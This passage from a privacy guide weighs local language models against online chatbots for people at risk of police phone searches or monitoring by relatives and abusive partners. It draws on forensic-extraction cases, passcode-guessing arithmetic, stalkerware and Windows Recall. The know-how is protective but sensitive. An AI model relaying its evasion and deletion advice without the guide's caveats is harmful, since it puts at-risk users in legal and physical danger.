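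These stories probably make a clean phone look safer than it is. ARTICLE 19 left out some interviews with people who still had cases against them, and people in prison are hard to interview. The man with the old phone also wore clothes that did not make the police suspect him, so the phone may have been only part of the reason the police released him.

An empty phone can also raise suspicion. If a young man's phone has no photos, messages or browsing history, he has evidently deleted them or left his real phone somewhere else. The advisers Guo and colleagues interviewed gave a similar warning about second phones. It is unknown how often an empty phone makes things worse, and ARTICLE 19's cases mostly suggest the opposite.

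The safest choice is probably an ordinary phone with family photos, football results and work messages, but none of the dangerous material. A local model that stores no history suits such a phone. An owner who also uses the model for recipes or English homework can truthfully explain why it is there.

### Tools that copy a whole phone

Police in many countries also use extraction tools. An officer connects the phone to a computer or a special device, and the tool either uses the passcode or exploits a flaw in the phone's software to get in. It copies as much of the storage as it can, and a second program sorts the copied data and makes it searchable. The best-known supplier is Cellebrite, an Israeli company.

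Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has found traces of Cellebrite's tools on activists' phones in several countries. The Kenyan police arrested the pro-democracy activist Boniface Mwangi in July 2025 and kept his Samsung phone for nearly two months. When he got it back, it no longer required a password. The Hacker News' *Citizen Lab Finds Cellebrite Tool Used on Kenyan Activist’s Phone* (2026) reports that Citizen Lab has high confidence that someone used Cellebrite's technology on the phone around 20 and 21 July, while the police had it. The tool could have copied everything on the phone, including messages, passwords and private files.

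In Jordan, Citizen Lab examined court documents and four related phones belonging to a political activist, a student organiser, a human rights advocate and another member of civil society. According to The Media Line's *Jordan Used Israeli Tech To Extract Data From Phones of Activists*, the authorities copied a lot of data from the phones between early 2024 and mid-2025. Tools that extract data from phones can also recover some material that users believe they have deleted.

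The Russian case is older, but Citizen Lab published it only in June 2026. Officers detained the opposition politician Andrei Pivovarov at a St Petersburg airport on 31 May 2021 and seized his iPhone 12 and MacBook. He refused to give them his passwords. The Insider's *Russian security services broke into opposition activist Andrei Pivovarov’s iPhone* describes a report by Interior Ministry experts, who used Cellebrite's tools to extract data from WhatsApp, Telegram and Viber on the phone. They then searched the data for the name of his organisation, Open Russia, and the names of colleagues and his partner. They could not get into the MacBook because its disk was encrypted.

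Cellebrite said in March 2021 that it was ending its business in Russia. *Russia used Cellebrite tech to hack prominent activist* (Krapiva and Oribhabor, 2026) emphasizes that the authorities used the tool after that announcement. Cellebrite replied that the hardware predated the current sanctions and that Russia used it without consent, according to *Russia allegedly used a forensics platform to hack an activist's phone* (Tate, 2026). The company also says that such old equipment would not work on modern devices. Even if that is true, it did not help Pivovarov, whose phone was less than a year old. A supplier's promise to leave a country therefore gives little protection to people whose phones are about as old as the equipment left behind.

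Police in democracies use these tools too. Statewatch's *UK police using Israeli tools to scrape devices of pro-Palestine activists* (2026) reports that police in Manchester used Cellebrite's systems to take messages from activists' phones.

Tools that copy files from a device make a local model's hidden files easier to find. An officer who searches by hand may never open the app that runs the model, but if a tool copies the app's files, a search for a name or word can find it in a chat with the model as easily as in WhatsApp.

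Most people at risk are more likely to face a search by hand than a technical break-in. Mwangi and Pivovarov are prominent politicians, and only four of ARTICLE 19's 93 interviewees reported a technical break-in. Those four reports vary in strength. A Lebanese woman watched officers connect her phone to a laptop and pass its pictures around. A Tunisian said the police "hacked into my account" after a Facebook password failed, which could mean they reset or guessed the password. ARTICLE 19 could not tell whether such break-ins were systematic.

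### Why a phone resists better when it is off

A locked phone and a phone that is switched off both ask for a passcode, but they protect their data differently. The difference lies in where the encryption keys are:

1. When a phone starts, its personal data is encrypted. The keys to that data are themselves locked, and opening them takes both the passcode and a secret built into the phone's chip.
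2. When the owner enters the passcode for the first time, the phone unlocks the keys and holds them ready for use.
3. When the screen locks again, the phone keeps most of these keys available. Without them it could not show who is calling or receive messages in the background.
4. When the owner switches the phone off, the keys disappear until someone enters the passcode again.

An extraction tool that exploits a flaw in a locked phone can often read most of the phone's data if the owner has unlocked it at least once since it last started. If the phone was off when it was seized, the same flaw gives the tool mostly encrypted data, and the tool then has to find the passcode to read that data.

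How long that takes depends on the passcode. The chip normally slows down repeated guesses or blocks them, but some tools have found ways around this on certain models. Apple designed iPhones so that each guess takes about 80 milliseconds even then. The longest time a tool would need to try every code is:

number of possible codes × 0.08 seconds

A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so it would last 13 minutes at most. Six digits would last 22 hours and ten digits about 25 years. These figures assume the owner chose the digits at random. The tool can try common codes first, so it would find a birthday or a repeated digit much sooner.

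Recent iPhones restart themselves if nobody has unlocked them for about three days, and many Android phones now do the same. This protects a phone held in evidence for longer than that, but not one that an officer connects to an extraction tool before the restart. Switching the phone off before a checkpoint or a protest gives the same protection immediately.

The developer of a runner can also protect chats on an iPhone by storing them in files whose encryption keys the phone discards a few seconds after the screen locks. By default, the keys stay available until the phone restarts, so a tool that breaks into a locked phone can reach the chats.

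### When the police make the owner unlock it

None of this protects a person if the police force them to unlock the phone. Seven of ARTICLE 19's 93 interviewees had set their phones to unlock with a face or a fingerprint, and the police made all seven unlock them that way, using violence in five cases. ARTICLE 19 reports violence in every case in its short summary, but its full findings do not support this. In Lebanon, an officer kicked a handcuffed person to the floor and pressed the person's finger against the phone. The Media Line describes a detainee in Jordan who refused to give a passcode and reportedly had to unlock the phone by facial recognition.

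One argument for using only a passcode is that an officer can use a prisoner's finger without cooperation, whereas the prisoner can refuse to give a passcode, delay, or claim to have forgotten it. ARTICLE 19 concludes that unlocking by face or fingerprint leads to further violence, but seven cases can't establish that, because police also beat people to get passcodes, and the research has no comparable rate of violence for interviewees whose phones used only a passcode.

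Fifteen of the 93 people took serious risks to keep the police out of their phones. They broke or hid them, refused to give the passcode or, in a few cases, erased the data. Some succeeded. One person in Lebanon held out against a threat of rape and finally unlocked the phone, but first set it to lock itself again after five minutes. Others had no real choice. "There is no way to resist physically," said a Sudanese interviewee who expected to be tortured until the phone was unlocked.

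Users should plan for the possibility that they might have to give up the passcode. Encryption protects them if the phone is lost or stolen, or if the police try to unlock it without their help. If the police can make the owner unlock it, the only conversations they can't read are those that are no longer on the phone and can't be downloaded to it from an online account.

### Comparing the two ways a conversation can get out

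The man whose parents want him to marry can use a calculation to decide which danger to deal with first. Suppose his risks in the coming year are a 0.5% chance that a provider discloses his chats and a 10% chance that the police search his phone (both numbers are invented). Suppose also that the two events are independent, that the police always find a saved history when they search, and that if he saves no history, they still find revealing traces in one search out of ten.

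The chance that at least one of the two routes exposes him is:

1 − (1 − chance through the provider) × (1 − chance through the phone)

With an online chatbot and a saved history, this is 1 − 0.995 × 0.90 = 10.45%. Without a saved history, the chance through the phone falls to 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%, so the total is 1 − 0.995 × 0.99, or about 1.5%. A local model removes the provider from the calculation. The last column of the table swaps the two chances, which might fit someone who uses a domestic chatbot in a hostile state but is rarely stopped by the police.

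| What he uses | Provider 0.5%, phone search 10% | Provider 10%, phone search 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Online chatbot with saved history | 10.45% | 10.45% |
| Local model with saved history | 10% | 0.5% |
| Online chatbot without saved history | About 1.5% | About 10% |
| Local model without saved history | 1% | 0.05% |

In the first case, moving to a local model while keeping the history lowers his risk only from 10.45% to 10%, while staying with the online chatbot and saving no history lowers it to 1.5%. In the second case, most of the risk comes from the provider's copy, so clearing his history barely lowers it unless he also leaves the provider.

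If the chance of a search is 10%, moving to a local model helps as much as saving no history only when the chance of disclosure by the provider reaches about 9%. A user who thinks a phone search is clearly more likely than disclosure by the provider should therefore stop saving history before moving to a local model. A local model that saves no history has the lowest risk in both columns.

The table's assumptions matter more than its exact figures. The two events are probably not independent, because police who suspect a man may search his phone and also write to the provider. If providers disclosed chats only for people whose phones the police had searched anyway, the first figure would be 10% instead of 10.45%, and a local model with a saved history would give no benefit. The table also overstates the risk of online chats without a saved history, because it assumes that the provider is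 as likely to disclose them as saved ones, although OpenAI normally deletes temporary chats within 30 days.

Frequent searches change the result quickly. If a volunteer in Sudan passes a checkpoint every week and has a 2% chance of a phone search each time (also an invented number), the chance of at least one search in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵², or 65%. A search would probably reveal a saved history. If the volunteer saves no history but a tenth of searches still find traces, the chance of exposure over the year is about 10%.

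The calculation covers only the exposure of a conversation, not the possibility that the runner itself makes an officer suspicious. It also counts a provider's disclosure to a distant court as being as harmful as a police officer reading the chat aloud at the station. A user who thinks one is much worse should give it more weight.

### Precautions before, during and after a search

The most effective precautions, saving no history and leaving names out of chats, need to be in place before anyone has a reason to search the phone. They also protect other people, because police often pursue the suspect's friends next. In Lebanon, officers posing as a woman messaged her contacts, but her friends weren't fooled because they knew she could not write.

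Advisers generally recommend using a long passcode, installing software updates promptly, and turning off face and fingerprint unlocking. People who find it too much trouble to type a long passcode every day can leave face and fingerprint unlocking on and turn it off when they expect danger. Many phones have a shortcut for this in the power menu.

The simplest precaution for someone summoned to a police station is to leave the phone at home, as ARTICLE 19 found people in Egypt often do. Someone who has to carry a phone can sign out of online chatbots and switch the phone off before reaching a checkpoint, protest or border. The person should carry a lawyer's number on paper and make sure a relative or friend knows where they are going and which lawyer to call.

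How a person should respond to a search depends largely on the officer, the country and what the person can endure. Asking for a lawyer, or asking to open the phone only in front of a prosecutor, helped one of the Egyptians, but in another country the same request could lead to a beating. Advisers can discuss these choices in advance, but nobody who is safe can tell someone else how much violence to accept to protect a phone.

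A phone that comes back from the police may no longer be safe. Mwangi's no longer had a password, and an officer could also have installed software on it. The owner should stop using the phone for anything private, change important passwords from another device, and warn the people whose messages were on it. It is better not to erase the phone at once, because an organisation that helps activists may be able to examine it first. Citizen Lab could show what had happened in Kenya, Jordan and Russia only because traces remained on the devices.

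A government can also use spyware to get into a phone without seizing it. Spyware with full access could read a conversation with a local model as the user types it, even if the runner saves nothing. The Hacker News reports that in May 2024 the Angolan journalist Teixeira Cândido opened a link sent over WhatsApp that installed the spyware Predator on his iPhone, which was running an outdated system. He removed the infection, apparently without knowing it, when he restarted the phone that evening. The attackers sent 11 more links over the next six weeks, which he seems not to have opened. Updates and regular restarts are therefore worthwhile even for people who don't expect their phone to be searched or seized.

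### When deleting data becomes a crime

Many people protect their privacy by not saving chats or by deleting them on a regular schedule. But deleting chats after an investigation has begun can be a crime, even if the chats were harmless. In many countries, it is enough that the person knew, or could have expected, that the authorities would want the data. The prosecutor may then have a stronger case over the deletion than over the original accusation.

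Countries differ on when deleting data can become illegal. The trigger may be a summons, a search warrant, an arrest or only a credible warning that one of these is coming. Automatic deletion is particularly risky, because a person who knows about an investigation may have a duty to turn it off. Anyone in this position should ask a lawyer before deleting a chat, uninstalling the software that runs the model or resetting a phone.

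Erasing a phone remotely after the police have taken it is riskier still. Officers may keep the phone in a bag or box that blocks its signal, so the command may never arrive. If it does arrive, it leaves a clear record of when the owner sent it. A Sudanese interviewee protected the data on a phone during an arrest with what they called a "kill mode", which made the phone look empty. That may have been reasonable in a country where the law offered little protection, but it would be a poor model for the woman in Indiana, whose lawyer can challenge a search in court.

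Refusing to give a passcode can also be an offence. In the United Kingdom, a person who ignores a formal legal notice to hand over a password can go to prison. American courts have often allowed suspects to withhold a passcode but not a fingerprint, though they still disagree about the limits. A user who travels should check each country's rules before the journey, when it is still lawful to leave the conversations behind.

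## Using a local model on a shared or monitored device

A local model can make things worse for someone hiding their activity from a relative, because the app, the model and the stored history are all on a device the relative can reach. Police usually have to stop or arrest someone before they can read a phone, but a husband, mother or brother can pick it up at home every day, may know the passcode, and may have paid for the phone.

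### Families that share phones

Women in South Asia own fewer phones and laptops than women elsewhere, and their families expect them to share a phone and let relatives see what they do on it. *Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women* (Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues, 2018) describes how women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh keep some privacy anyway. The women locked the phone or individual apps, deleted content, used private modes or avoided some technology altogether, and only avoidance leaves relatives nothing to find.

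In some communities, locking an app may prompt the questions the user hoped to avoid. Chakraborty and Garg found that married women in rural India avoid being visible online but share their passwords and accounts with their families. TARSHI's *On knowing too much*, an essay on rural digital life, describes a woman whose peers ridicule her as an "expert" because she chooses privacy. They assume she has something to hide and present their watching as care.

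*Ask this from the person who has private stuff* (Naveed, Naveed and colleagues, 2022) studied 17 men and 23 women in Pakistan. Men and women differed in how they understood privacy and in what they knew about protecting it. Many people used modified apps to get the privacy they wanted. Someone with this habit could easily install an altered version of a program for running a local model.

These studies describe what relatives do but can't show how often they do it. They all come from South Asia, and there is less evidence about phone sharing in the Middle East and Africa. Some Africans use a shared computer instead. Guo and colleagues cite research on Kenyan cybercafés, where customers rely on staff for security advice, although staff often put convenience first.

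There is more evidence of what can happen once a family finds out. *All This Terror Because of a Photo* (Human Rights Watch, 2023) draws on interviews with 90 LGBT people in Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Tunisia who had been targeted online by police, gangs or others. After online harassment that included being publicly outed, people reported violence by relatives, threats to their lives and attempts to change their sexuality. These cases began with social media posts, but the man whose parents have found him a wife has no reason to expect a milder reaction if they find a saved chat.

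### Abusive partners

An abusive partner often needs no technical skill to spy on a victim. *A Stalker's Paradise*, an 89-participant study by Freed, Palmer and colleagues, found that abusers often got into the victim's phone or account and used the ordinary menus, or installed a ready-made spying app. An abuser with that access can open the past chats saved in a local model app as easily as the photo gallery.

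Defences against online crime are mostly designed to stop attackers who want money, according to Bellini, so they can overlook a partner who wants control. A woman who hides an app from such a partner could be in danger even if he finds only recipes in it, because he may treat the hiding itself as defiance.

### Software that reads the screen or keyboard

Software that records the keyboard or screen can capture a conversation with a local model even if the program running the model saves no history, because the user still types the question and reads the answer on the device.

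Keeping the phone offline only delays the problem. Spying software can save the text and send it when the phone reconnects, which on a family phone may be within minutes.

Stalkerware is commercial spying software that someone with access to the phone installs. On Android, it often uses the accessibility permission, which is meant for apps that help people with disabilities. An app with this permission can read text that other apps display. State spyware can do similar things without anyone touching the phone, as in the Predator attack described earlier.

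An employer or school that manages a laptop can usually see which programs are on it and can install monitoring software. Some Android phones keep work apps in a separate profile, which limits how much an employer can see of the rest of the phone. The owner of a fully managed device can see much more, so an at-risk user should keep private questions off it.

Apps that a government requires people to install are harder to judge. Phones normally stop one app from reading another's private files, so such an app shouldn't be able to open the runner's history without special permissions. But it may be able to search shared folders, and a model transferred by memory card may still be in one. Because public model files have known checksums, the app could recognise the model even if the user had renamed the file. It is unknown whether any government looks for models this way.

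Guo and colleagues warn that deleting an abuser's stalkerware can lead to physical violence. When the reports stop arriving, the abuser knows that it has been found. Someone who discovers stalkerware may be safer if they keep using the phone for ordinary things and ask for help from another device.

### Microsoft's Recall

Windows has its own screen-recording feature, Recall, which takes a picture every few seconds, recognises the text in it and lets the user search the results. A search for "gay" could then find a conversation with the model even if the runner saved nothing.

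Most people don't have Recall. It runs only on Copilot+ PCs, which contain a special AI chip, and fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers can run it, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*. Microsoft released it to Copilot+ PC owners in April 2025, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch* (2026). It is off until someone turns it on. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot is getting a dedicated screenshot tool in Windows* (2026) adds that Recall encrypts its screenshots and requires Windows Hello, the system for signing in with a face, fingerprint or PIN.

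Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) promises that Recall's screenshots stay on the computer and that other Windows users on it cannot see them. This helps if each family member has a separate account, but not if they all share one. Kaspersky's *Should you disable Microsoft Recall in 2025?* (2025) warns about someone who knows or can guess the PIN. A husband who has his partner's PIN could perhaps turn on Recall and look through the screenshots a week later. A forum post, *Windows Recall requiring facial or fingerprint recognition?*, describes a computer where Recall no longer accepted a PIN alone. That requirement would make it harder for him to see the screenshots, unless his fingerprint also opens the account.

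Other programs are a risk too. In April 2026, the security researcher Alexander Hagenah published a tool that extracts Recall's pictures and text once the owner has signed in. The BL:UF reports that the tool needs no administrator rights and that a second researcher confirmed the method. Microsoft replied that this kind of access is consistent with the protections it intended.

Some developers keep their programs out of Recall. In *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, jlund (2025) announced that Signal's Windows app would block Recall by default. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal blocks Microsoft Recall from recalling* explains that Signal uses the same copy protection that stops people from taking screenshots of Netflix. The browser company Brave blocks Recall in every tab and points out that Windows gives programs other than browsers no equally precise way to opt out. The ad blocker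 AdGuard also blocks Recall by default, according to Engadget's *Brave and AdGuard now block Microsoft Recall by default*.

Recall does not save private windows in the browsers it supports, but it does record ordinary programs such as LM Studio unless they block it or the user excludes them. So when Recall is on, using an online chatbot in a private window can leave less behind on the computer than using a local model. A user with some skill can run a local model with llama.cpp and open its chat page in a private window of a supported browser. This should keep the conversation out of Recall and the browser's history, though the program and the model file are still on the disk.

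Users should check the Recall setting again after large updates. *Windows 11* (2026), a German news item from November, reports that Microsoft apparently plans to extend Recall to more users after making changes. The company is also testing Context Vault, a separate app that users add material to by hand. It takes no automatic screenshots, according to TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*.

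### A local app and a private window on the same family phone

Suppose a woman shares an Android phone with her husband and his mother, and wants to ask a language model about contraception. She could install an app that runs Gemma 4 E2B on the phone, a download of about 2.5 GB. Or she could open a private window in the browser already on the phone and use an online chatbot that requires no account.

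| Where someone could look | Local app with stored history | Online chatbot in a private window |
|---|---|---|
| App list | A new icon | Nothing new |
| Storage settings | An app or file of about 2.5 GB, near the top of the list | No noticeable change |
| App store account | A record that she installed the app | Nothing |
| Past questions | In the app until she deletes them | Gone from the browser once she closes all private windows |
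| Screen, if someone takes the phone during the chat | The conversation | The conversation |
| Router or mobile network | One large download | Contact with the chatbot every time |
| Provider's server | Nothing | The questions and the phone's internet address |

The model's size is a problem on a cheap phone because it takes up about 2.4 GB, as much space as 800 typical photos. When storage is nearly full, anyone who wants to take a picture will look for something to delete. The settings usually list the largest apps first, so that person may notice the one containing the model.

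She could delete each conversation by hand, but she has to remember every time. As an invented example, suppose she has two chats a week and forgets to delete one in 20, and that half of the forgotten chats are still there when a relative looks. The chance that a relative finds at least one during a year is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁴, or 93%. She also has to remember to close a private window, but that is quicker than finding the delete button in an app. A local app that discards every chat on closing would make deletion just as easy, but it would still leave the icon and the 2.5 GB on the device.

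Bookmarks and downloaded files remain after a private window closes, and some keyboards may keep suggesting words typed there. Parental control software can block private windows or record the sites they open, and stalkerware can still read the pages. The worst mistake would be to sign in with the family's Google account when the chatbot suggests it, because a woman's questions could then also appear on her husband's laptop.

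An online chatbot leaves less on her phone, but the provider gets a copy of her questions, and she needs a connection and one that works in her country. This is usually a good tradeoff if the danger is her relatives and they can't get records from the company. She should still leave out anything that identifies her.

The answer changes if the provider is in a hostile state or if the state punishes people for the subject the user wants to ask about. The man whose parents want him to marry may have to hide from both his brothers and the government. If his phone is his own and his brothers rarely open it, a local model without stored history is the better choice. If they check it every night, neither a local model nor a hosted one is safe enough for a question about being gay.

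### Profiles, hidden apps and second devices

Some Android phones allow several user profiles, each with its own apps, files and passcode. An app for running a local model in one profile does not appear on the home screen of another. But the phone lists the profiles, and the person who set it up can usually delete the others. If a woman's husband set up the phone, he can see that she has a profile and may ask her to open it. On a Windows computer, an administrator can normally get into other people's files, so a separate account gives little protection to a user whose brother manages the computer.

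Recent iPhones and some Android phones can also hide an app or lock it. This works well against a child who wants to play games or a cousin who borrows the phone to make a call, but someone who checks the storage settings or the app store account's history may still find the app. On a shared phone, a fingerprint lock may open for everyone whose fingerprint is registered, so a separate code for the hidden app is safer if the phone allows one.

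With all these methods, a relative who finds the lock can demand that the user open it, and the user then has to refuse or reveal the conversation. A visible, boring app with no stored history may be safer than a hidden one, because the user would only have to explain an interest in AI.

A second phone keeps the conversation off the family phone, but it has to be kept and charged somewhere. If it uses the home Wi-Fi, it appears in the router's list of devices. A husband who finds it may assume that his wife is having an affair, and the harmless chats on it may not persuade him otherwise. A trusted friend could keep the phone at her home, which removes most of these problems, but the user can only ask questions when she visits.

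Borrowing a friend's phone for half an hour is often simpler. It doesn't need a local model, since nobody is checking the friend's phone. A cybercafé is riskier because its staff control the computers and may know the family.

### When to use no chatbot on the device

An at-risk user should not ask private questions on a device if they suspect it has spyware, or if a relative could take the phone at any moment and discovery could lead to violence. A better runner does not remove these risks. They also should not ask a chatbot on that phone how to remove the spyware, because whoever is watching could read the question. The answer might also be wrong. Guo and colleagues cite a test in which language models promoted misconceptions about security and privacy in almost a third of the scenarios.

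Calling a helpline from the same phone can be just as dangerous. The Internet Democracy Project quotes an account of women in India facing domestic violence who were afraid to call one because the phone records the number. The next person to use the phone can call that number. Deleting the entry may not be enough if a woman's husband receives an itemised bill. She could call from a friend's phone, a workplace or a clinic, or ask someone she trusts to make the first call. She should also tell the helpline whether and when it is safe to ring back.

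Reporting a blackmailer to the police is not always safe. Human Rights Watch documented six LGBT people whom the authorities arrested after they reported blackmailers. A gay man in a country where this happens should first contact a local LGBT organisation or a lawyer, using a phone that neither his family nor the blackmailer can access.

Survivors of abuse also need technical help from a person. *Is my phone hacked?*, by Freed, Havron and colleagues, studies a service that offers survivors computer-security consultations because they have few other places to get help. An adviser can examine the phone and ask what the partner would do if he noticed a change, which a scan cannot determine.

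Whether a local model is a good choice can change when the user leaves an abuser. *Stories from survivors* (Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues, 2017) divides survivors' use of technology into three phases: physical control by the abuser, escape, and life apart. While the abuser has physical control, he can pick up the survivor's phone and find the model. During the escape, a question about a shelter or a bus timetable can reveal where she is going, so she should ask it on a device he has never handled. Once she lives elsewhere, a local model on a new phone can help her write letters to a court or a landlord. She should set up that phone with new accounts and passwords and not restore it from the old phone's backup, since he may still be able to sign in to the account that holds it.
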